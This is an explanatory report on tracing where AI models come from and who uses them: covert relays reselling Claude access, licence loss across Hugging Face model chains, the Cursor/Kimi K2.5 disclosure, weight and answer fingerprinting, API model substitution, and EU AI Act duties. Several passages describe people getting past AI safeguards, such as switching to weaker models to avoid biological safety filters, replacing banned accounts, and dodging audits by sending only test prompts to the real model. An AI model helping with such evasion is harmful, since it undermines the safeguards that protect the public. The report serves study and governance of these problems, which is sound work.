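Identity checks hinder relays more when the host bans accounts quickly. Suppose a verified identity costs a relay $30 and the account supplies $1,000 worth of use before Anthropic bans it. The check adds 3% to the relay's costs, which a buyer getting an 86% discount would hardly notice. If Anthropic bans the account after $60 worth of use, the check adds 50%. These figures are invented, although Qian cites eye scans for another identity system that sold for less than $30.

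Relays have often replaced banned accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. In May, Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to American models. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

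Some users have switched models rather than accounts. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weaker models because the company's biological safety filters blocked the requests on stronger ones. In both cases, limits on what the model would answer seem to have had more effect than limits on who could open an account.

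Nobody has measured how many people the bans have deterred. People who gave up don't appear in counts of relays or reports of abuse, so the published evidence probably makes the checks look less effective than they are. But the evidence does show that people willing to pay can usually still get access.

### Enforcement and the case against tighter bans

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026) describes the trade as an illicit distribution layer and argues that Washington already has the tools to act against it. Resellers shouldn't be too hard to find, since many advertise publicly. Some also depend on American infrastructure, as the 304 relays on rented American servers did. But no hosting company is an obvious chokepoint. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no provider hosted more than about 11% of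 them.

Another option is to punish the companies that benefit. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba has American investors and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argues that punishing named companies is a more promising deterrent than trying to dismantle the market, but doubts that Washington will risk its relations with Beijing. The Commerce Department reportedly planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions.

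An Atlantic Council analysis objects that lists of names go out of date as companies change their structure, and recommends rules that also cover subsidiaries and resellers. The MiniMax shell company illustrates the problem. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that trade secret law fits distillation better than copyright does, because American copyright protects only work with a human author and a model's answers have none.

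Uren expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable for everyone probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of that model, but it also stopped legitimate use. Qian adds that each new check creates business for people who deal in stolen identities. If someone sells a face scan to pass Claude's check, a fraudster may later use it to open a bank account.

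Another argument in Lawfare is that denying access encourages China to build alternatives. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of token traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures don't show that restrictions caused the shift. The models are also cheap, which would attract customers anyway, and OpenRouter's users may differ from the rest of the market.

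Regional bans also make tracing harder. If Anthropic sold to Chinese universities and software firms, it would have their names and could compare their requests with their stated uses. At present, their requests reach Anthropic through the same false accounts as the distillers', which makes the distillers harder to pick out. Legal sales would move some of these requests out of the false accounts, but Anthropic restricts such sales on national security grounds, and a customer with a genuine account could still misuse the answers. Customers who switch to an open-weight model on their own machines no longer send requests to an outside host.

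## How much of an open model's later history is recorded?

When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, the model's developers and outsiders learn about its later use mostly from what those people choose to publish on Hugging Face and GitHub. People share models and datasets on Hugging Face, and code on GitHub.

### What people do with a downloaded model

Besides fine-tuning a downloaded model, people can add an adapter to it, merge it with other models, or compress it. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only together with the original model, whose own weights stay unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Compression makes a model smaller, usually by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) or by removing weights that contribute little (pruning).

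A model uploaded to Hugging Face gets its own page, which has an optional field for naming the base model. A firm that doesn't share its new model creates no page.

| Step | Possible public record | What usually leaves no record |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, merging or adding an adapter | A new page, if the maker uploads the result, and the parents' names, if the maker gives them | Versions that a firm keeps for itself |
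| Compression | A new page, often with a telltale ending such as "GGUF" in the model's name | Copies that users compress on their own machines |
| Republication | A second page with the same weights | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Use in a product | Code on GitHub that loads the model by name | Products with private code, and the people who use any product |

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Of these, 29.6% declared a base model and only 7.1% declared their training data. Some of the others have no base model because their makers trained them from scratch, so the first figure doesn't show how many base models went undeclared.

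Researchers can recover more links by also reading page descriptions and looking for clues in models' names. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, did this for 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. In a sample, about 94% of the links matched GPT-5's judgements, or about 85% when the type of change also had to match. The method seems reliable for publicly mentioned links, but it can't find the rest.

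### Why downloads don't measure use

Hugging Face also publishes download counts, but they are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A test program that downloads a model every night adds 365 downloads a year without serving any users, while a company could download the same model once and put it in a product with a million customers.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, many because their file format can run hidden code when someone loads the model. One of them, a small model that classifies the sentiment of text, had more than 655,000 downloads but appeared in only 449 projects on GitHub, or about 1,460 downloads for every visible project. Private products, automatic downloads and abandoned experiments could all account for the difference, and the download count doesn't distinguish between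 them.

Public code is still useful for sending warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in at least one GitHub project. They also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones and more than 1,200 applications that used them on Hugging Face's hosting service. Someone sending a warning could contact the owners of all of these, but would have no list of the companies that use the same models in private code.

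### How licences get lost

A licence is one of the few records that are supposed to stay with a model when it is passed on. It states what people may do with the model, and its copyright notice names the owner, so an intact licence also helps with backward tracing.

In their February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced chains from training dataset to model to application. They kept Hugging Face models with at least one "like", looked up the base models and datasets that the models' makers had declared, and searched GitHub for Python code that loaded the models rather than just mentioning them. They found 124,278 chains, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

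In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, model and application all had a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These licences allow almost any use, but anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers had both.

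Applications rarely kept even the few complete notices. The researchers checked 2,104 links from a model with complete documentation to an application that used it, and the application had kept the model's notice in 121 of them (5.75%). The omissions are bad for the model's owner, but an investigator could still trace these applications because their public code contains the model's name. If a product's code is private, the notice may be the only clue to which model it uses.

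In July 2026, largely the same team published a second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). It traced 232,270 chains using similar methods and found that 62.3% passed through at least one item with no known licence. By default, the owner of an unlicensed work keeps all rights to it. Yet in 88.8% of the chains that started with an unlicensed dataset, the model had a definite licence. This resembles Rubaya coltan receiving a genuine Rwandan tag, although a developer may add the licence through carelessness rather than fraud.

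The 62.3% is a share of chains, not products, and a popular dataset can be part of thousands of chains. ImageNet-1K, an image collection with no declared licence, reached 1,709 applications. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data acquired a definite licence. Settling the rights to a few dozen or a few hundred datasets would therefore fix the licensing problem in a large share of the chains. The 62.3% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted vague labels such as "other" as unknown.

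Even when all three items had a known licence, 37.5% of the chains lost at least one type of licence. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but each type of licence with stricter conditions survived in 7% or fewer.

### What this means for restrictions on use

Some AI licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. In the July audit, applications kept this type of licence in only 4.2% of their links to models that had one. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has this type of licence. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped it.

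This test is harsh, because an application's licence may be meant to cover only the application's own code. The restrictions on the model inside still apply even if the programmer didn't repeat them. But a company that builds an employee-monitoring tool on an application labelled MIT has little reason to check the model's licence for a ban on surveillance. It could break the ban without knowing, and the model's developer probably wouldn't find out either.

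Xu and colleagues traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, covering up to ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, 59% would show one after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three.

They also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which rules applied to a model, given its own licence and those of its ancestors. One step from the original, this was possible for 38% of models. The share rose above half at some depths between two and four steps, then fell to 9% at seven. The researchers call the point where it drops below 20% the "governance horizon". The name wrongly suggests that the first six steps are safe, since most models fail the test after one step. However, the method counts a licence as missing evidence unless it is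 recognisably permissive or restrictive of harmful uses, so some models that fail may have clear licences of another kind.

Strict licence terms persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues found that in packages for the programming language Python, these terms also weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off instead of disappearing. The comparison is rough because the two measurements aren't identical. One likely reason for the difference is that a Python package may not run unless it lists the packages it needs, whereas a fine-tuned model runs just as well if its maker leaves the base-model field empty.

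The researchers simulated three rules Hugging Face could impose to improve its licence records. Under the first, a model without a licence automatically inherits the strictest licence among its parents. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if its parents' licences agree. These two rules gave nearly identical results. Neither changed the seven-step horizon when applied to fewer than half of the unlicensed models, because many families contain no licence to inherit. The third rule requires every model it covers to have a declared licence. Applying it to three-quarters of the unlicensed models extended the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. But the simulation gave a restrictive licence to any model with nothing to inherit, so a complete record could still be wrong.

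### Tracing back through published documents

A model's ancestry includes the model it started from and any other models its developers used to write training examples, filter data or grade answers. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced these connections by hand for 15 families of foundation models, mostly from their technical reports and the papers behind the datasets and models those reports mention. It recorded 1,161 items, including datasets, models, tests and websites, and 2,778 dependencies among them. Some items were nine steps back from the finished model.

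One case concerns OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers avoided building directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence, but they used prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3. Some of those prompts came from another dataset, Big-Math, whose makers had rewritten them with Llama 3.1. The OLMo developers had checked their immediate sources, but Llama's output had entered the data several steps earlier. Whether that breaks the licence is a separate legal question.

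The maps depend entirely on what developers disclose. OLMo 3's map has 681 items and Claude 4's has 56, mainly because the Allen Institute publishes more than Anthropic does. Hong and colleagues used one document per item and stopped tracing whenever they reached a website, an API, another foundation model or an unnamed item, so nine steps is a minimum. The 2,778 dependencies also include tests that developers ran on the finished models, which didn't affect the weights.

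The maps also trace only what went into a model, leaving out its applications and users. Meta therefore couldn't use OLMo 3's map to list everything that descends from Llama. It would need a map of every other model, including those whose makers publish nothing.

Software can speed up the work of tracing dependencies. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built an AI agent called ModSleuth that reads reports, code and dataset pages, then repeats the search for each source it finds. For four well-documented releases it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. The models' own developers had not known about several of them. A law requiring developers to disclose every dependency would therefore be limited by what they know, as well as by what they are willing to disclose. ModSleuth reads only official documents, so the researchers treat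 its results as a lower bound.

### How developers check a model's ancestry

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had managed to trace a model beyond its immediate parent.

To confirm what the base model was, 60% of publishers and 40% of users relied on the platform's labels and descriptions. Many also relied on academic papers or the publisher's reputation. Only 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspected the weights or audited the model manually. The obstacles they named included information scattered across several sites (54% of publishers and 42% of users) and base models that their creators hadn't documented (40% of publishers and 45% of users).

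Nearly two-thirds of the publishers who answered a question about incomplete documentation said time pressure often or always got in the way. Far fewer blamed trade secrets or competition. Most of the gaps may therefore come from a lack of time, which better tools could help with. But only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted took part, and people with something to hide were probably less likely to reply or admit it.

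Both groups in the survey said that when they suspect a base model has a security flaw or a bias, they rely more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing its dependencies. Testing can show whether a developer's own product has the problem, but it doesn't help find other products built on the same base model.

### Bills of materials and signed files

An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model or product, would put these records in a standard form. It covers the base model and its version, the datasets, the licences and how these relate to one another. Software companies already make such lists for ordinary code, often in the SPDX format, whose version 3.0 has a section for AI. The maker of the clinic's note-taking app could list the base model, the hospital data used for fine-tuning and the software that runs the model. If the base model's developer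 later found a defect, every company with such a list could search it for the affected version.

Few developers seem eager to use AI bills of materials. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, these aren't yet widely adopted or well supported by software. When asked which measures would meet resistance, 60% of publishers and 35% of users picked a requirement to use SPDX's AI section. No users picked it as one of the most helpful measures. Publishers worried about the work involved. Users doubted that automatic tools would get the contents right, and one complained that the tools "can't actually see inside the model".

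This objection is fair, because a tool that compiles a bill of materials can list only what someone has recorded. If the maker of a base model never named its training data, that data will be missing from the bill for every product built on the model.

To let others check that a model file came from the developer named on it, the developer can calculate a hash of the file and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A fine-tuned model has a different hash, so to continue the record, its maker has to sign the new file along with a statement that gives the parent model's hash.

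A valid signature on that statement proves who made it, but the statement can still be false. For example, a company could fine-tune one model and sign a statement naming another as the parent. End-use certificates can also be validly signed and false.

There is little evidence that developers check signatures. Starting from 1,156 files in 817 projects, Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that used flagged models and found none that verified where a model came from. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because developers who check are less likely to use flagged models. Companies could also check models before they reach the code. Still, signing gives little protection if the programs that load models ignore the signatures.

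### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the American coding-software company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. In the announcement, Cursor claimed "frontier-level coding intelligence" but didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who goes by Fynn worked this out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests and found one addressed to a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an account belonging to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, the kind of training Cursor had added. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection in the previous version, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

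The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is better supported because it describes the method and quotes Fynn's post, but Moonshot employees may have examined the model too.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base model next time. Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base and said Cursor had chosen it after comparing how well candidate models handled code and how efficiently they ran.

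Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot and Fireworks were therefore in a position to know what Cursor was using, unlike Cursor's customers.

VentureBeat says the launch may have breached the attribution terms of Kimi's licence, a modified MIT licence. The partnership may have had its own terms, so Cursor's silence doesn't establish a breach. VentureBeat also suspects that Cursor kept quiet because investors valued it as an AI research company and because a Chinese base model might worry government and business customers. Sanger's apology didn't address the motive.

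None of the licence audits could have found this connection, because they rely on public pages and code. Download counts wouldn't have revealed it either, because Cursor's users, reportedly more than a million a day at the time, could use Composer 2 without downloading Kimi. Fynn found it only because Cursor had left the base model's name in the request. If Cursor had used the name "composer-2" instead, an outsider would have had to test the model itself for signs of its origin.

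The base model became a political problem for Cursor later in the year. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's developer, in August. In November, two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Faisal (2026) writes in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere had told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

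## Can testing a model or product reveal which model it came from?

When the records of a model's ancestry are missing or false, testers can test the model itself for a fingerprint, a measurable trait of the weights or answers that a model tends to share with models derived from it. They can compare two models' weights, compare their answers, or look for a mark that the developer put into the original model before release.

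| What the tester compares | Access needed | Changes the test usually tolerates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both models' weights | Fine-tuning, compression, many merges | Distillation, and heavy cutting followed by retraining |
| Answers | Permission to send prompts to both models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Extensive retraining |
| A developer's mark | The secret needed to find the mark, and permission to send prompts | Depends on the mark; many older ones don't survive fine-tuning | Any model released without a mark |

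Access often decides the method. Cursor's customers, for example, couldn't have compared Composer 2's weights with Kimi's, because they could only send it requests.

### Comparing weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Two models that start with different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they are trained on the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble those of the model it came from.

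*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a formal test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to disprove, is that two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and a tester can shuffle their order without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, the original order should match the other model no better than a shuffled one. The researchers shuffled one model 99 times. For unrelated models, the original order had only a 1% chance of matching better than all 99 shuffled versions. Faster versions of the test gave far smaller probabilities.

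The researchers ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models built to the same design as Meta's Llama 7B and detected all 69 related pairs. One of the models had gone through further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly found no relationship.

These tests need models of the same design. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compares models of different sizes and also measures how much less a tester can detect without access to the weights. With each method set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing weights caught 98.8% of 83 documented parent-child pairs, while an existing method that compares answers caught 66.3%. The one pair that the weight comparison missed involved a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then using distillation.

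Ritch then checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two of the models showed no sign of descending from the listed parent. Several others were related to the listed parent but much closer to another model. For instance, eight listed the chat version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models but were almost identical to the version before chat training. The mismatches are worth asking the uploaders about, but they don't prove the labels wrong.

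A tester may not need to download a whole model to identify its parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up about 15 gigabytes. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. One model's maker had published a mixture of 36%, 34% and 30% of three parents, and the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. But it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded the parent from 32 layers to 48.

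### Comparing answers

If a company offers its model only through an API, an outsider can examine only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses those answers. Suppose a startup says it trained its model from scratch, but a tester suspects that the startup fine-tuned a model called F. The figures below are invented.

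1. The tester starts from the null hypothesis that the startup's model resembles F no more than it resembles unrelated models.
2. The tester chooses ten reference models that do similar work and can't be ancestors of the startup's model.
3. All the models get the same 1,000 short, random prompts. The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way.
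4. The statistic is the share of prompts for which two models produce the same next token. The startup's model agrees with F on 400 prompts (40%) and with the closest reference model on 330 (33%).
5. The tester calculates how likely such a gap would be by chance:

*z* = (0.40 − 0.33) / √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 / 1,000) ≈ 3.25,

where 0.365 is the average of the two shares. A *z* of 3.25 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%.

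F has to beat all ten reference models, and any of the ten comparisons could favor F by chance. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the tester applies stricter limits to most of the comparisons, down to 0.5%. The result meets even the 0.5% limit, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis. If the closest reference model had agreed on 390 prompts, the gap could easily have been due to chance.

The 5% covers only chance in which prompts the tester drew. Two unrelated medical models may agree often because they were trained on similar textbooks, and comparing them with reference models without medical training would make it look as if one was derived from the other.

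Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes. The choice of reference models mattered even more. With only four, picked at random, fewer than 10% of the matches in the more varied collection were correct.

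The same approach works for images. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Ha, Ding and colleagues send detailed prompts to a suspect model and to a reference pool of known base models. Software turns each picture into a set of visual features. The researchers then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much two distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. A hypothesis test decides whether the suspect was trained from scratch or fine-tuned, and if it was fine-tuned, the system names the likely parent. The researchers report high accuracy across seven base models and many fine-tuned versions, and also used the system to trace models from popular online platforms.

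Fine-tuning can completely change an image model's style, colours and composition, but the model may still fill gaps in a prompt with the same sort of object as its parent model. *CSF* (Lee, Koo and Kwak) therefore uses unusual prompts that leave part of the picture open and records what kind of thing the model draws there.

### Marks placed by the developer

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it, before release, to respond to certain secret prompts in a distinctive way. Anyone who knows the prompts and the expected responses can later use them to test a suspect product. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same odd responses, so a match is strong evidence that the product is built on the developer's model.

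The main weakness is that further training can erase the mark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares a new mark with two older ones on three models of up to about 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning with an adapter, the new mark still worked every time. One older mark had disappeared from all three models, and the other had disappeared from two and worked 40% of the time in the third.

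The new mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices. It appears only in answers to a chosen type of prompt, such as prompts in French. Because the pattern runs through whole answers, it doesn't depend on the model memorizing a few secret phrases. It also survived compression and paraphrasing, though its designers chose the tests.

Developers can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded. A developer may also have to reveal part of the secret behind the mark to prove copying in court, and that makes the mark easier to remove from other copies.

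### Models altered to hide their origin

Most of these accuracy figures come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Neither Ritch nor Nikolić and colleagues tested deliberate evasion, which someone who has broken a licence has good reason to try.

Someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats Zhu and colleagues' original tests, so they designed another that first works out which parts of the two models correspond. It gave near-zero probabilities for all 69 related pairs. They then took a fine-tune of Llama 2 and retrained a large part of one layer from scratch, doing this separately for each of its 32 layers. The test detected the relationship every time. However, it has no mathematical guarantee, and they never retrained all the layers at once.

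Ha and colleagues also report high accuracy after someone had edited the images or slightly altered the model's weights. But Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim to catch anyone willing to do large-scale retraining. A match is therefore stronger evidence that a model came from another than a failed match is that it didn't.

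Distillation is harder to detect because the new model never contains the old one's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent by definition. Comparing answers may not help much either. In seven cases that Ritch examined, too few to settle the matter, distillation typically hadn't brought a model's answers any closer to its teacher's. If Chinese companies did train on Claude's answers, as Anthropic says, testing their published weights wouldn't reveal it.

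### Why a match can easily be wrong

Even an accurate test produces many false matches when real descendants are rare. Suppose a developer scans 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from its own. The test catches 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 95 of the 100 descendants, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,900 models, which is 99. The chance that a flagged model is a real descendant is

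95 / (95 + 99) ≈ 0.49,

or slightly less than half.

| Models tested | Descendants caught | Others wrongly flagged | True matches | False matches | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, with 100 descendants | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10,000, with 100 descendants | 98.8% | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10,000, with 100 descendants | 66.3% | 1% | 66 | 99 | 40% |
| 10,000, with 100 descendants | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
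| 200 suspects, with 100 descendants | 95% | 1% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

The second and third rows use the rates Ritch measured for weights and for answers. Cutting the rate of false flags to 0.1% improves the result a great deal, but catching nearly every descendant hardly improves it at all. The last row shows why the same test works much better when the tester already has reason to be suspicious, such as a model name left in a request.

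Confirming a false-flag rate that low requires testing a very large number of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 pairs, but a test with a true rate of 2.8% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 models would produce more than 270 false matches. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so their tool gives no firm verdict in uncertain cases, and its strongest finding is that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent.

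A dispute from July 2025 shows the danger of interpreting a similarity score without a baseline. An anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in a Qwen model. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. People argued about the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. That comparison made the result look more serious, but no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

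A second test removes many false matches only if its errors have different causes from the first test's, as with identity checks. Two tests that both react to shared training data would make many of the same mistakes.

### Which model is an API really serving?

API customers face a related problem because they can't see whether the model they ordered is the one that produced the response. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a provider secretly serves a different model from the one it advertises. Some relays appear to do this to save money.

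A tester who can also use the official API can send both services the same questions and compare the answers. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in which facts they get right. It detected all 155 substitutions in an experiment with 16 API endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

Zhang and colleagues audited three relays and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity test. They also ran the test on endpoints whose true model they knew, where it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so errors alone are unlikely to explain 11. In four of the 11 failures, however, the answers looked like those of a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a relay trying to save money would be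 unlikely to choose as a substitute.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee the same service either. The test identified all three relays' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model, yet these endpoints did very badly on the medical questions. A relay's settings or added instructions might explain the poor results, but the test can't show the cause.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit covering more relays, tested 20 that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Answers from seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more differed significantly from the official answers. The researchers didn't choose the relays at random, and they don't claim to know which model any relay used.

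When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. A single test is therefore weak evidence of what a relay will serve next month. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, so a relay's own counts may be unreliable for comparing quantities along the chain.

Relays can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which is much harder to detect. Suppose the official model gets 90% of the test questions right and the cheaper one gets 50%. If a relay always uses the cheaper model, about 20 questions to each service are usually enough to notice. If it uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, its score falls only to 86%, and a tester needs about 1,000 questions to each service for an 80% chance of noticing.

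*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. Ordinary changes in settings affect all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces some answers that look wrong under any setting. Scoring each answer requires running the advertised model, so the method suits open-weight models better than Claude or GPT.

Dishonest providers can also prepare for tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider might recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites researchers who trained a weaker model to pass as a stronger one in fingerprint tests. Special hardware could produce a signed record of which model ran, but a relay that substitutes models has no reason to install it.

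### What a test of origin can't show

Suppose a test shows that the clinic's note-taking app uses a descendant of a base model with a known defect. The base model's developer can warn the app builder, but the result doesn't reveal which clinics use the app or what doctors do with the notes. The tester also had to know about the app and have access to it. Outsiders can't test a hospital's private copy if only the hospital can query it.

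Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, found similar limits when they studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA discloses that it built some of them on Qwen weights. When the researchers compared answers from 1,159 models, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the nearest neighbours of these Nemotron models, but only 14.9% of the catalogue. For Nemotron models built on Llama, the share was 3.9%.

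The figure for models built on NVIDIA's own weights was 20.4%, also above the catalogue average. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the similarity, but the test can't distinguish this from other causes.

A fingerprint can help a government worried about Chinese models find out whether a bank's Nemotron model contains Qwen weights. The government might also want to know whether the bank's data leaves its premises or who can update the model, but as Chang and colleagues point out, similarity between models doesn't answer such questions. The bank could run a Qwen descendant only on its own machines, or use a purely American model on a server that someone else controls. An inspector would need the bank's contracts, account records and network logs to find out where the model runs and who controls it.

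## Who is legally required to know or disclose how a model is used?

An inspector who wants to see a bank's contracts or a cloud company's logs needs a law that requires someone to keep those records and hand them over. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act mostly requires model developers to describe their models to the firms that build on them, while US federal rules focus on chips. Neither generally requires developers to find out who ultimately uses their models.

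### What developers in the EU must pass on

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and the firm that puts one on the EU market its "provider". Article 53 requires a provider to write two sets of documents. The first describes how the provider trained and tested the model, and regulators can ask for it. The second is for application builders and must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, the uses its provider forbids, its licence, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

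The maker of the clinic's note-taking app could learn a lot from these documents, but Article 53 doesn't require the model's developer to ask what the app does or which clinics buy it. The developer could publish the documents on its website without ever learning that the app exists.

Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write either set. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", which is presumed if training took more than 10^25 operations. So the exemption covers many of the smaller models that people can most easily run unobserved. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude some licences that look open, such as those that require large users to negotiate a separate commercial agreement.

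The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

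### When a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning it takes. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a firm as the provider of a new model if its modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk.

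Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and an app builder fine-tunes it with 10^21. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% of the original computing power, far below the limit. Most firms that adapt models are probably in this position. Williams and colleagues note that the AI Office has indicated that it expects very few of them to be covered.

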